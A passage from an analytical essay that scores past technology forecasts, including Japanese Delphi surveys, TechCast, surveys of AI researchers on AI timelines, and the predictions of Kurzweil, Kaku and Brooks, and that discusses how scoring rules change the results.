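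One later check supported Sackman. In *Should we trust the oracle?*, Kreling asked contributors to a 1969 Delphi forecast to review their predictions. The forecasts had been too optimistic, and many contributors had become thoroughly disillusioned with the project.

### Japan's record since 1971

Japan has the longest series of results. Its government has carried out a national Delphi survey about every five years since 1971, each looking roughly 30 years ahead. The first covered 644 topics and the fifth, published in 1992, covered 1,149. Both surveys received more than 2,000 replies. Expert groups later judged that about 70 per cent of the topics in the first five surveys had come about, fully or in part (Yokoo, 2011, *Have Past Foresight exercises been able to correctly indicate future directions?*).

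This figure depends heavily on counting forecasts that were realized only in part. In 1992 the experts expected AI technology that mimics the brain's thought processes to arrive in 2017. The assessors judged it partly realized by the end of 2009, although no computer could hold an ordinary conversation at that time. *Study about the realization rate of the Delphi survey* (2011) separates full from partial realization for assessments made about 20 years after each survey.

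| Survey | Fully realised | Partly realised | Not realised |
|---|---|---|---|
| First (1971) | 28% | 36% | 36% |
| Fifth (1992) | 10% | 58% | 32% |

Some of the unrealised topics were not yet due, so these percentages understate the experts' success. But the assessors did not compare the expected year with the actual one, because they often could not tell exactly when something had happened. A topic expected in 1985 that arrived in 2005 therefore counts as realised. The 70 per cent is good evidence that Japanese experts knew which developments were plausible, but little evidence of how well they predicted the dates.

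Individual topics show what can go wrong. Four surveys in a row included a way to stop cancer from spreading through the body.

| Survey | Date expected |
|---|---|
| 1977 | 1993 |
| 1982 | 1999 or 2003 |
| 1987 | 2002 or 2005 |
| 1992 | 2007 or 2011 |

The third to fifth surveys each gave two dates because two panels considered the topic. The forecast date was always between 15 and 21 years away, and the ninth survey, in 2009, moved it to 2023. Platt had complained that AI enthusiasts kept pushing their deadline back as time passed, and these large panels of medical experts did the same.

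Expert forecasts could also be much too late. Respondents to the sixth survey expected livestock to be cloned from adult cells in 2015. Just after the survey, in February 1997, scientists announced that they had cloned a sheep, Dolly, this way. Yokoo blames the method, because a median hides the views of the few people who see a breakthrough coming. Gordon and Helmer had also conceded this problem. They thought the remedy was to have dissenters explain their views and let the rest of the panel respond, and they regretted not having done this more thoroughly.

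Repeating the questions seems to change the answers less in Japan than it did at RAND. In *The 10th Science and Technology Foresight*, Yokoo and Koshiba found that a second round pushed the expected date two or three years later for about 20 per cent of topics. The main effect was to bring the answers closer together, which makes a forecast look more certain whether or not it has become more accurate.

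### TechCast

TechCast replaced the fixed rounds with a website. *Forecasting the technology revolution* (Halal, 2007) calls TechCast's approach an improved Delphi method and reports 100 experts. *IT, Digital Economy, and Global Change* (Halal, 2016), a set of slides, reports 130. TechCast's editors collected background data on each technology, including trends for and against it, market sizes and other people's forecasts. The experts read this and entered their own estimates and comments, and TechCast kept updating the results. Its main chart gives a "most likely year" for each technology.

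According to Hopkins's (2010) review of Halal's 2008 book *Technology's Promise*, TechCast expected smart robots by 2020 and artificial intelligence by 2025. The 2016 slides forecast that "weak AI" would replace routine knowledge work in about 2025, plus or minus six years, and that AI comparable to humans would arrive in about 2040. Weak AI falls short of machine intelligence as Vinge or Kurzweil meant it, since a program can do routine work such as processing invoices without being able to do everything a person can.

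Halal also listed "Singularity arrives" among his wild cards, with a probability of 51 per cent, between a shift in the climate (48 per cent) and energy weapons (58 per cent). The entry has no date or definition, so no outcome can show whether 51 per cent was a good estimate. If it referred to the 2020 to 2030 scenario on the next slide, it would conflict with the 2040 date for human-level AI, because a Singularity in Vinge's sense requires machines more intelligent than people.

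Another problem is that the background slide on AI includes Kurzweil's forecast of a $1,000 computer with the power of the brain by 2020. Cooper, in *Future May Depend on Learning to Develop a Global Conscience*, reports a conference talk in which Halal made the same prediction without mentioning Kurzweil. A reader who found it in both places might think that a large panel had confirmed Kurzweil's date, when the panel's organiser was only repeating it. Experts who see a famous forecast before giving their own are also likely to stay fairly close to it. They may have good reasons to agree, but their estimates are no longer independent evidence.

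### Testing TechCast's claimed accuracy

Halal claimed an average error of "+1/-3 years". On the slide, he defines the status quo as 100 per cent uncertainty, then subtracts 30 to 40 per cent for the background data and the same again for the experts' judgement, leaving about 30 per cent. These are round numbers, and he does not derive them on the slide from a list of past forecasts and outcomes. Hopkins had already complained that the book offers no track record, and thought readers would need one to take it seriously.

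The claim also omits how far ahead the forecasts were made. An average error of three years would be excellent for forecasts made 20 years ahead, about as good as Farmer and Lafond's result for transistors, but poor for forecasts made three years ahead. TechCast kept revising its dates, so the error would look much smaller if measured from the last revision before an event than from the first forecast.

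Four of the 2016 forecasts have a numerical threshold and a clear enough outcome to test.

| Forecast | TechCast's year | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Half the world's people online | 2019 ± 2 | 2018 or 2019 |
| Half the world's workers in services | 2020 | About half by then |
| 60 per cent of people in cities | 2020 | About 56 per cent in 2020, with 60 per cent likely around 2030 |
| World population growth down to 1 per cent a year | 2029 | About 2020 |

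Two of these forecasts were right to within about a year, and two were off by nine or ten years. The average error is nearly five years, although half of the forecasts looked only four years ahead. Four forecasts are too few to establish TechCast's accuracy, and none of them concerns a breakthrough of the kind Halal mainly dealt with. But they illustrate why slow changes are hard to date. The urban share of the population rises by less than half a percentage point a year, so an error of four points in the share becomes an error of about ten years in the date.

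The AI forecasts are harder to score. In 2020, factories and warehouses had robots with cameras and some ability to adapt, which might satisfy a loose definition of smart robots. A strict definition would require a robot that could do general housework, and nobody was selling one then. The forecast for routine knowledge work covers 2019 to 2031, so it remains open.

### Surveys of AI researchers

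Researchers can also survey people once, without feedback. Seth Baum, Ben Goertzel and Ted Goertzel surveyed 21 people this way at the 2009 conference on artificial general intelligence, a term for AI with the breadth of human abilities. Most expected human-level AI in the coming decades. Since they had chosen to attend a conference about building it, they were probably more hopeful than AI researchers in general.

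Katja Grace of AI Impacts and her colleagues tried to avoid this bias by writing to everyone who had recently published at leading AI conferences. They ran the survey in 2016, 2022 and 2023 (Adamczewski, 2024, *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*). According to AI Impacts, they asked some participants when unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and others when, for any occupation, people could build machines to do the work better and more cheaply.

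| Year of survey | Respondents | Even chance: every task | Even chance: every occupation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | About 2140 |
| 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 |

In 2023 the question about occupations gave a date 69 years later than the question about tasks. It should have been no later, because an occupation is made up of tasks, and machines that can do every task better and more cheaply can also do every occupation. Perhaps "occupation" made people think of nurses, judges and other workers who seemed hard to replace, while "task" made them think of the short exercises on which researchers test AI. As in Tversky and Kahneman's experiment with professional forecasters, different people answered the two questions.

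The press usually reports the earlier date, as in PYMNTS's *AI Experts Predict Human-Level Intelligence Could Arrive by 2047*. The same survey would also have supported a headline about 2116, and the answers don't show which question wording better captured what the researchers thought.

The single date also depends on how the analyst combines the answers. Each respondent gave three pairs of years and probabilities. Adamczewski explains that the analyst has to fit a curve to each person's three points and then merge the curves, and that both steps involve judgement. For example, if three researchers put the chance of machine intelligence by 2040 at 90, 60 and 5 per cent, the average is 52 per cent and the median is 60 per cent. If the third figure were 45 per cent, the average would rise to 65 per cent and the median would stay the same.

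Between 2022 and 2023, the forecast date for machines being able to do every task moved 13 years closer. OpenAI had released ChatGPT in between, and many researchers had evidently not expected a program to be so capable so soon. They were right to revise their forecasts, but the size of the change shows how uncertain the earlier date was, even though it came from more than 700 specialists. Surveying more researchers gives a more precise estimate of what they believe, but it does not make the date more accurate if they all lack the same information.

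These surveys also show how unusual the forecasts for 2020 were. In 2016 the typical AI researcher thought that machines able to do every task were about 45 years away. At that time Kurzweil expected human-level AI in 13 years, and Halal's slides put it about 24 years away. By 2023 the researchers' estimate had fallen to 24 years. Their predicted date had stopped receding as time passed, unlike the predicted date for a treatment to stop cancer spreading.

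The most recent large panel answers questions far more often. The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies forecasting methods, launched the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel in June 2025. Its members include AI scientists, people in industry, economists, policy researchers and "superforecasters", who earned the name by predicting world events very accurately in earlier tournaments. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) reports that in the first three rounds experts spent a median of 44 minutes on each survey and wrote more than 460,000 words to explain their answers. Sackman's complaint about snap judgements applies much less to this panel.

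The eighth round ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), both experts and superforecasters expected AI to have a larger impact than they had nine months earlier. Informed opinion was still moving in the same direction as in 2023, so a date forecast in any one round may soon be outdated.

Frequent surveys can include questions about the near future, which organisers can later score. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* describes one such exercise with 421 participants. Scores let readers give more weight to people who have been right before, which neither RAND in 1964 nor TechCast's readers could do. Still, someone who predicts next year's test results well may have no special insight into the 2040s, when outcomes may depend on discoveries that nobody has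 made yet.

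## Scoring the predictions made for 2019 and 2020

Kurzweil's 1999 book, *The Age of Spiritual Machines*, makes far more checkable predictions than the handful in TechCast's forecasts. It has chapters on life in 2009, 2019, 2029 and 2099, and the 2009 and 2019 chapters each contain more than a hundred statements that we can now check.

### Kurzweil's predictions for 2019

In the spring of 2020 Stuart Armstrong, then a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, divided the 2019 chapter into 105 statements and asked for volunteers to judge them. Forty-six people signed up, 34 sent back ratings, and 24 of those rated every statement, for a total of 3,078 judgements. Armstrong told them to judge the statements against the world of 2019, before the pandemic, and to ignore whether a statement was bold or obvious. Slashdot's *How Accurate Were Ray Kurzweil's Predictions for 2019?* gives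 the resulting percentages, which add up to 101 because of rounding.

| Rating | Share |
|---|---|
| True | 12% |
| Weakly true | 12% |
| Cannot decide | 10% |
| Weakly false | 15% |
| False | 52% |

Kurzweil's score is 12 per cent if only "true" counts and 24 per cent if "weakly true" counts as well. It rises to 29 per cent if "weakly true" earns three-quarters of a point, "cannot decide" half and "weakly false" a quarter. The score is low under all three methods because more than half of the judgements were "false".

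The volunteers thought the most accurate prediction was that a human underclass would still be an issue. They ranked second the prediction that people would protect their privacy with nearly unbreakable encryption, while databases recorded almost every move they made. The first required only that an old problem persist, though Armstrong pointed out that many people in 1999 expected technology to end it. The second was much harder to foresee before smartphones existed.

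Five statements, all about virtual reality, were judged false by every volunteer who rated them. Kurzweil had expected phone calls to include three-dimensional images so convincing that a caller might seem to be in the room. He had also expected people to touch one another through a network for medical examinations and sex, and often to prefer virtual sex even when their partner was nearby.

Kurzweil's record on computing was mixed. By 2019, carbon nanotube circuits had not replaced silicon, and electronic memory had not completely replaced spinning disks. He did better on software. In 2020 a reader commenting on Armstrong's earlier assessment, *Assessing Kurzweil* (2013), noted that good speech recognition, translation apps and glasses that caption conversations had arrived only in the previous few years. The reader doubted that anyone in 1999 could have predicted them by extrapolating from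 the methods then in use, which makes Kurzweil's dates for them impressive.

Kurzweil's predictions about medicine did badly. He expected life expectancy to exceed 100 years, but the blog post *Kurzweil's bad predictions about 2019* (2019) gives the actual figure in the United States as 78.9. These examples suggest that he overestimated changes in hardware and biology more than changes in software. But when one of Armstrong's readers searched the ratings for groups of statements that did well or badly together, the strongest pattern explained only 14 per cent of the variation.

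### The predictions for 2009 and the figure of 86 per cent

Armstrong had tested the chapter on 2009 in the same way, dividing it into 172 statements. His nine volunteers rated 42 per cent true or weakly true and 46 per cent false or weakly false. A second group, recruited through a website that awarded points for good deeds, was harsher, rating 30 per cent true or weakly true and 57 per cent false or weakly false.

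The two groups judged the same statements on the same scale but differed by 12 points, so it is difficult to say how much worse Kurzweil did over 20 years than over ten. Between the two chapters, his score fell by 18 points measured from the first group's score, but by only 6 measured from the second's. Farmer and Lafond's work on technology costs would lead one to expect a fall, since errors grow with the forecast horizon.

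Kurzweil's own assessment is far higher. In *How My Predictions Are Faring*, Kurzweil (2010) counted 147 predictions for 2009 and rated 115 entirely correct, 12 "essentially correct", 17 partially correct and 3 wrong. The first two groups make up 86 per cent of the total. He called a prediction "essentially correct" if it was only a few years from coming true, which he thought close enough because his chapters were set a decade apart.

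His tolerance for lateness explains little of the gap. Without the 12 late predictions his score would still be 78 per cent, nearly twice what Armstrong's more generous group gave him. The main disagreement is about what his predictions meant. He had predicted that personal computers would be "commonly embedded in clothing and jewelry", and he counted this as true because people carried phones in shirt pockets and clipped music players to their sleeves, although neither device was built into the clothing.

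Some of his other defences are better. Critics said he was wrong to predict that most portable computers would lack keyboards, but the full passage describes devices that make calls, give directions and monitor the body, so it is reasonable to count phones as portable computers. Critics also said that translating telephones did not exist in 2009, but several translation apps were on sale for mobile phones by the end of that year.

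IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil's Slippery Futurism* argues that Kurzweil's clearest successes were often unoriginal and that his other predictions had so many loopholes that they were almost impossible to disprove. It cites an earlier count in which Kurzweil found 108 predictions for 2009 and rated 102 of them (94 per cent) correct or essentially correct. Between them, he and Armstrong have counted 108, 147 and 172 predictions for that year in the same book, so any percentage depends on what counts as one prediction.

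The lowest figure, 7 per cent, comes from Dan Luu, a software engineer who examined the track records of well-known futurists in 2022. He was responding to Peter Diamandis, who founded Singularity University with Kurzweil. Diamandis had repeated the 86 per cent figure in an article that linked to Wikipedia's list of Kurzweil's predictions. Luu scored an archived copy of that list from the time of the article.

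Luu's result does not directly contradict Kurzweil's, because they scored different sets of predictions. Kurzweil scored the 147 predictions for 2009 from a single book, though Diamandis described them as all the predictions Kurzweil had made since the 1990s. Luu scored the Wikipedia list, which draws on several books and target years. Luu was also the only judge, so we can't tell how much another reader's scores would have differed.

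| Judge | What they judged | Target year | Right, or nearly right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil | 147 predictions | 2009 | 86% |
| Armstrong's nine volunteers | 172 statements | 2009 | 42% |
| Armstrong's second group | 172 statements | 2009 | 30% |
| Armstrong's 34 volunteers | 105 statements | 2019 | 24% |
| Luu | Wikipedia's list | Several | 7% |

Only the first three rows concern the same chapter. Among those, the independent judges' scores are more reliable than Kurzweil's own, because he resolved nearly every ambiguity in his own favour. About a third to two-fifths of his predictions for 2009 were right, and about a quarter of those for 2019.

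### How the scoring rule changes the result

The first statement on Armstrong's 2019 list shows how much a prediction's score depends on the scoring rule. It has two parts, that computers are "now largely invisible" and that they are embedded everywhere, with seven examples: walls, tables, chairs, desks, clothing, jewellery and bodies.

In 2019 people spent hours a day looking at phones and laptops, so the first sentence was false. About half of the second sentence was right. Computers were common on walls (thermostats and alarm panels), on wrists (smart watches) and in bodies (pacemakers and hearing implants). They were rare in tables, chairs, desks and clothes, although somebody sold a computerized version of each.

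| Rule | Reasoning | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Strict | Every part must be true | 0 out of 1 |
| Lenient | Examples of every kind exist | 1 out of 1 |
| Sentence by sentence | First false, second half right | 0.5 out of 2 (25%) |
| Claim by claim | "Invisible" false, three of seven places right | 3 out of 8 (38%) |

The same prediction can therefore score anywhere from zero to full marks depending on the rule, even when everyone agrees on the facts about 2019. The strict rule suits a reader who wants to rely on the whole prediction. The lenient rule is close to the one Kurzweil used for clothing and jewellery, and it makes failure almost impossible because someone has usually built at least one example of what was predicted.

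Splitting a passage also gives it more weight in the total. The statements about virtual touch depend on one another, since doctors cannot examine patients by touch through a network that does not transmit it. The technology did not appear, so the predictions about its medical and sexual uses failed too, and Kurzweil lost several points for one mistake.

Splitting a prediction can also help the forecaster. Kurzweil predicted that by 2009 intelligent roads would be in use, mainly for long-distance travel, and that local roads would still be mostly conventional. Under a strict rule the whole prediction is false. Armstrong counted it as two predictions, so a volunteer who rated the first false and the second true gave Kurzweil one out of two, even though he was right only that local roads would stay mostly the same.

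### Was he right but ten years early?

The 2009 chapter only partly supports a claim Kurzweil's defenders often make, that he gets events right but dates them about a decade too early. The chapter already allows a full test, because its predictions should have come true by 2019 if the claim is right. Some did come true late. For instance, speech recognition became about as accurate as human transcribers on many kinds of recording. But Kurzweil had also expected people to create most of their text by speaking, and in late 2026 most people still typed. Intelligent roads were 17 years overdue by then, and engineers had built the intelligence into cars instead, so that prediction is unlikely to come true later.

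For the 2019 chapter the defence sets a deadline of 2029, three years away at the end of 2026.

| Prediction for 2019 | Around 2019 | Late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| People begin to have relationships with automated personalities, as companions and teachers | Few people did | True |
| Most computation goes to neural networks and genetic algorithms | False | Probably true of neural networks, false of genetic algorithms |
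| Electronic memory has fully replaced spinning disks | False | False, since data centres still buy hard disks |
| Nanotube circuits are common | False | False |
| A fully convincing environment of touch is widely available | False | False |
| Life expectancy exceeds 100 | False | False, at about 79 in the United States |

The defence works best for software and fails for the touch environment and nanotubes, which show no sign of becoming common by 2029. It fails most clearly for medicine. Luu points out that in 2001 Kurzweil expected life expectancy to be rising by more than a year every year within ten years, but by 2016 he expected this by 2029. The predicted date had moved 18 years later in 15 years, so it was further away than when he first made the prediction.

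In another version of the defence, everything takes twice as long as Kurzweil thought. Counting from 1999, his predictions for 2009 would then come true in 2019 and those for 2019 in 2039. The predictions for 2009 can't be used to tell this version from the one in which he was ten years early, since they would come true in 2019 under both. In 2020 one of Armstrong's readers gave about a 15 per cent chance that Kurzweil was ten years early and about a 25 per cent chance that he expected everything to happen twice as fast as it does.

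A rising score would not be enough to confirm either version. Many of the statements are predictions that something will exist or be in use, and these normally stay true once they become true, so their ratings can improve with time but can hardly fall. Suppose a forecaster starts with 24 correct statements out of 100, and each of the other 76 has a 5 per cent chance of coming true each year. After ten years about 30 more will have come true, raising the score to about 54 per cent, even if the forecaster chose the original dates at random.

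Statements about how people usually live can become true and later stop being true. Kurzweil expected most teaching and meetings to take place remotely. The pandemic briefly made this true in many countries in 2020, until schools and offices reopened. A fair test of the defence would rescore both kinds of statement in 2029, along with other people's predictions from the 1990s, to see whether Kurzweil's scores improve faster.

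The defence also conflicts with Kurzweil's original reason for studying trends. He explained in 2010 that he wanted to time his own inventions, because most inventors fail by being too early or too late. A prediction that comes true ten years late is wrong for that purpose.

### Kaku's predictions for 2020

The physicist Michio Kaku thought he had a more reliable method. For his 1997 book *Visions*, he interviewed more than 150 scientists over ten years, and he presented his dates as an emerging consensus among the people doing the research. He wrote that some developments would come by 2020 and others between 2050 and 2100. He dismissed Kurzweil's predictions as "preposterous".

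Luu scored the book from the beginning to somewhere in the middle and gave Kaku 3 per cent, or 6 per cent if a prediction marked half right got full credit. These figures imply that Luu scored only about 17 predictions and that no other prediction earned any credit. With so small a sample, one more success would have tripled the 3 per cent score. Luu also left out everything Kaku said "may" happen, since such a statement cannot be wrong. This rule is sensible, but it limits the score to claims about which Kaku sounded sure.

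Luu found that Kaku shared some of Kurzweil's assumptions, including faster scientific progress and steady improvement in chips. Kaku expected the microprocessor to be obsolete by 2020, a prediction also made in "The Long Boom". He thought chip makers would run out of ways to print circuits with ultraviolet light, switch to X-rays or electron beams, reach the limits of those too, and then build computers that used light, molecules or DNA.

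By 2020 the most advanced factories were printing circuits with extreme ultraviolet light, which has such a short wavelength that researchers had once called it soft X-rays. A generous judge might give Kaku some credit for that step. But the chips were still silicon microprocessors. Although Kaku had consulted 150 scientists, he wrongly assumed that a replacement would be ready on time.

### A sceptic's record

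On 1 January 2018, Rodney Brooks, a roboticist who taught at MIT and co-founded the robot maker iRobot, published his predictions about self-driving cars, AI and space travel to calm what he considered wild expectations. He promised to score them every New Year's Day until 2050. In his notation, "NET 2028" means no earlier than 2028, "BY 2028" means by that year, and "NIML" means not in his lifetime, or after 2049 (Brooks, 2020). He colours a date green if it was accurate, red if he was too pessimistic and blue if he was too optimistic.

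This notation makes his predictions much easier to get right than Kurzweil's. A prediction of "no earlier than 2028" is correct if the event happens in 2028, in 2060 or never. Of his 18 predictions about cars, 17 give only an earliest date or are marked "not in my lifetime". A person who expected no progress would have been right on nearly all of those whose dates have arrived.

Brooks predicted, for example, that electric cars would not reach 30 per cent of US car sales before 2027, and some readers called him a pessimist. Their share in 2025 was under 8.5 per cent. His scoring system counts the prediction as correct, although he now thinks that even 2027 was probably far too optimistic.

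By the summer of 2026, Brooks had judged all of his predictions with a date before 2030. *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions* (Brooks, 2026) lists 19 still open, five of them marked "not in my lifetime". The table applies Armstrong's scale to some of the more informative predictions.

| Prediction | Brooks's date | What happened | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driverless taxis in 50 of the 100 biggest US cities | Not before 2028 | Waymo aimed for ten cities by the end of 2026 | True |
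| Driverless taxi that picks up and drops off anywhere in an area | Not before 2032 | Waymo offered something very similar in San Francisco by the end of 2024 | Weakly false |
| A "next big thing" in AI beyond deep learning | 2023 to 2027 | Large language models, 2023 | Weakly true |
| Talking agent with long-term context on sale | 2025 | Chatbots that could draw on earlier conversations | Weakly true |
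| Robot that helps old people with several physical tasks | Not before 2028 | No product and no reliable demonstration | True |
| A major city bans human drivers from a large area | 2027 to 2031 | No city was planning it | Lower limit true, upper limit doubtful |

The taxi prediction for 2032 is his most important miss. In a comment of January 2025 he admitted that Waymo's service "looks and feels like this", eight years early. But he left the prediction open because people in a control centre advise the cars when they get stuck. He had already set this condition in January 2019, when he wrote that a driverless taxi must have no human driver in the vehicle or operating it remotely. Waymo's helpers do something between driving a car remotely and leaving it alone. They can tell it to ignore a dead traffic light, for example, but they don't steer it.

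Brooks's treatment of the 50-city prediction is harder to defend. In 2026 he decided to accept services with remote helpers, because the world had changed, and his prediction still held. If he had also accepted them for the 2032 prediction, he would have had to colour it red. Like Kurzweil, who stretches the meanings of words to turn failures into successes, Brooks made a choice that protects his score, though his is milder and he explains it openly.

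His best-known success is his prediction of a "next big thing" beyond deep learning. In *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, Brooks (2026) gives himself credit for the date and for saying that somebody had already published the key idea, which Google researchers had done in 2017. He concedes that he had no idea it would be language models, and at the start of 2023 he still thought it might be a combination of neural networks and symbolic reasoning. Language models are also deep neural networks, so a strict judge would call the prediction false.

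He judges his prediction about the talking agent more strictly than he needs to. In January 2026 he wrote that he had been too optimistic, because language models had no proper memory of events. By then some commercial chatbots could draw on a user's earlier conversations, which meets a loose reading of "long-term context".

His scorecard also omits his general outlook on AI, because he attached no date to it. That outlook fared worse than his dated predictions. In January 2020 he wrote that there had been no big milestones in the previous year, that the results of enormously increased computing since 2012 were "not very impressive", and that he feared a collapse of the machine-learning bubble. OpenAI announced GPT-3 less than five months later. In contrast, he underestimated the difficulty of robotics. He had hoped for more progress on robots that climb steps in cluttered homes, carry parcels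 to the door or help someone out of bed.

### The missing comparison

A forecaster's score depends partly on which predictions they choose to publish. At the end of 2017, Brooks nearly predicted when Bitcoin, which then cost about $14,000, would fall to $200, but he left this out because he knew nothing about pricing cryptocurrencies. The omission was wise, and it also improved his record. Scores also leave out developments that a forecaster failed to mention. Brooks made no prediction about the Falcon 9, SpaceX's main rocket, which had flown 46 times when he wrote and 582 times eight years later.

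Luu's highest score, 100 per cent, went to the economist Bryan Caplan, who mostly took the cautious side of bets against people making rash claims. His score does not show that he knows more about technology than Kurzweil. Percentages from different lists are comparable only if the predictions were equally difficult, and Armstrong told his volunteers to ignore difficulty because it is hard to judge afterwards.

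The best remedy is to compare forecasters who answered the same question at the same time. Brooks keeps such a comparison for self-driving cars, a list of 20 predictions that car and technology executives had made by 2017. Eighteen were due by the end of 2025, and by his reading none had come true by then. His definition of self-driving is strict, but some of the predictions would also have failed under a looser one. Elon Musk's promise in April 2019 of a million robotaxis by the end of 2020 failed by any definition. Brooks clearly did better on this subject than the people he was criticising.

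Nobody has made an equally careful comparison for Kurzweil. Armstrong suspected that most people's predictions in 1999 about 2019 would have been much worse, but he did not test this. One of his readers remembered marking the predictions that seemed right in a copy of the book as a schoolchild in 1999, and those notes would have been a useful start. Another reader, commenting on the data behind *Assessing Kurzweil*, suggested a comparison with the dated predictions of Joseph McMoneagle, who claims to see the future psychically. McMoneagle expected an ordinary computer in 2008 to have 128 megabytes of memory, when new ones typically had at least ten times as much. Kurzweil would probably beat him easily. A simple extrapolation of 1999 trends would be harder to beat, because it would have come much closer than McMoneagle on memory and would not have predicted a life expectancy of 100.

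## How accurate technology forecasts are in general

Researchers have scored several other large sets of technology forecasts, including one made in the 1990s about 2020. Their results help show whether Kurzweil's 24 per cent for 2019 is unusually low.

### One book, three scores

In 1967, Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener published *The Year 2000*, which drew on five years of work at the Hudson Institute. It listed 100 technical innovations that they considered very likely by the end of the century. Albright (2002), in *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, asked eight experts from industry and universities to rate each one as 1 (a remarkable prediction that had come true), 2 (a good prediction that had come true), 3 ("not yet"), 4 ("just wrong") or 5 ("What were they thinking?"). About 45 of the 100 averaged 2 or lower, which counted as a success.

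This test was fairly strict, since an innovation that six judges rated 2 and the other two rated 3 would average 2.25 and fail. The judges gave their best ratings to cheap worldwide communication, computers in business, satellite television and lasers, and their worst to human hibernation, digging with nuclear explosives and cheap missile defence.

Andy Hines, who teaches foresight at the University of Houston, graded the same list and found that 49 of the innovations had clearly arrived by 2000 and another 25 had come close. Carie Mullins, an engineer at the consultancy Bryce Space and Technology, checked 32 forecasts from the book and also required the date to be roughly right. *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts* (Mullins, 2018) counts 12 of them as correct, or 38 per cent. The three scores are close together, although the judges and rules differed. Counting Hines's near misses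 would raise his score to 74 per cent, so the treatment of near misses matters more here than the choice of judge.

Kahn and Wiener had expected to do much better. They wrote that they would probably agree with 90 to 95 per cent of the estimates on their list. They also published a second list of 25 less likely innovations, which they called even bets, "give or take a factor of five", or between 17 and 83 per cent. Muehlhauser (2016), in *Evaluation of some technology forecasts from “The Year 2000”*, infers that they gave every item on the first list more than 83 per cent, and calls them hugely overconfident. Like "The Long Boom", *The Year 2000* disclaims any attempt to predict the future, but Muehlhauser reasonably takes this to refer to its broad scenarios and not to the list.

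### Information technology and physical technology

Albright also divided the 100 innovations into nine fields. About 80 per cent of those in computers and communication passed, compared with no more than half in any other field.

*Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon* (Kott and Perconti, 2018) found a similar pattern in forecasts for 2020. Kott and Perconti, both senior officials at the US Army Research Laboratory, took 81 statements from works published between 1991 and 2000, including an Army study, a think-tank report, a magazine article and a novel. Ten senior Army scientists rated the statements from 0 (not true at all) to 1 (entirely true). A technology scored 1 if anyone in a technologically developed country had proved a complete system in tests, offered it for sale or begun using it, even experimentally.

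The average rating was 0.76. The 38 statements about information technology, such as sensors, command systems and electronic warfare, averaged 0.87. The 43 about physical technology, such as weapons, vehicles and armour, averaged 0.65. Statements about sensors rated highest, at 0.95, and those about weapons aimed at visible targets rated lowest, at 0.50.

The weapons forecasts scored low partly because the forecasters disagreed. The nine statements in that group include two contradictory pairs, and at most one statement in each pair can be right. One writer said that ground vehicles and aircraft would not have laser weapons, while others expected aircraft to shoot each other down with lasers. The same writer ruled out electromagnetic guns, while another expected them on aircraft.

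Albright thought computing forecasts did well because capabilities were already rising and costs falling steadily in 1967. Dates are also easier to forecast when a steady trend is fast. Kott (2019), in *The Future of War Technology Whispers to Us From the Past*, compared the firepower of weapons from longbows to tanks and found that it had doubled about every 15 years since the 1830s. A forecaster who underestimates the necessary firepower by half will be about 15 years too early, but only two years too early if they make the same mistake about a chip whose performance doubles every two years.

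The information forecasts may also have been easier. One was that "computers will be widely used on the battlefield", which few people doubted in the late 1990s. Kott and Perconti did not rate difficulty, so their results don't show how much of the gap is due to trends and how much to easier predictions.

*How accurate is forecasting of military technologies?* (Kott and Perconti, 2025), a paper for the NATO Defense College, puts accuracy at "76% or better", depending on the definition. Kott and Perconti's 2018 study gives 81 per cent if every statement rated at least half true counts as correct, and 89 per cent if a forecast counts as correct when researchers have made significant progress and are still working on the technology. The last definition is too generous to be useful for judging predicted dates, because a forecast of controlled fusion would count as correct.

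### Getting the year right

Kott and Perconti asked only whether a technology existed by 2020. Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues also tested the timing in *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (2013). They counted a forecast as correct if the event missed the predicted year by no more than 30 per cent of the time between the forecast and that year. A forecast made in 1990 for 2000 had to come true between 1997 and 2003. By this rule, Kurzweil's 1999 forecast of human-level machine intelligence by 2029 would be correct if such intelligence arrived between 2020 and 2038.

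The rule penalises caution as well as optimism. The Japanese experts' forecast of cloned livestock in 2015 would fail because Dolly the sheep appeared about 18 years earlier, but Kott and Perconti would have given it the maximum score.

Fye and colleagues examined about 300 technology forecasts. Of those looking up to ten years ahead, 38 or 39 per cent were judged accurate, compared with only 14 per cent of those looking further ahead. Of the nine characteristics they tested, only the time horizon and the forecasting method made a statistically significant difference. Forecasters who extrapolated numerical trends were best at predicting when something would happen, while experts' forecasts were the most likely to come true eventually. Moravec, Bostrom and Kurzweil therefore used the more reliable method for their hardware dates, but they had no trend from which to predict when the software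 would arrive.

Mullins, one of Fye's co-authors, led a larger study for the US Defense Department in 2012. According to New Space Economy's *BryceTech Forecasting Retrospective Analysis and What It Says About Predicting Technology* (2026), the team extracted 2,279 forecasts from 300 documents and could check 1,055 of them. Forecasts based on numerical trends and those with short horizons again did best. The team could not build a model that predicted which forecasts would succeed, so knowing a forecast's method and horizon helps only a little in judging it.

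In a 2018 study commissioned by Open Philanthropy, Mullins applied the same 30 per cent rule to 435 forecasts with horizons of at least ten years, taken from 16 documents published between 1964 and 2000. Of these forecasts, 35 per cent passed.

| Subject | Forecasts checked | Passed |
|---|---|---|
| Population | 135 | 41% |
| Natural resources | 25 | 40% |
| Technology | 128 | 37% |
| Energy | 32 | 31% |
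| Environment | 24 | 29% |
| Economy | 91 | 18% |

The success rate did not clearly change with the horizon beyond ten years. It was 34 per cent at ten years, 33 per cent at 11 to 20 years and 36 per cent at longer horizons. Because the rule allows an error of three years for a date ten years away and nine years for a date 30 years away, a constant success rate implies that the typical error grows roughly in proportion to the horizon.

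Mullins's 37 per cent for technology is much higher than the 14 per cent in the 2013 study, although both used the same rule. One likely reason is that Open Philanthropy chose the documents partly for the rigour of their analysis. Forecasts from numerical trends again did best, at 48 per cent, and expert opinion did badly, at 16 per cent. But 60 of the 61 expert forecasts came from Gordon and Helmer's 1964 study, so the 16 per cent reflects that one early Delphi exercise more than experts in general.

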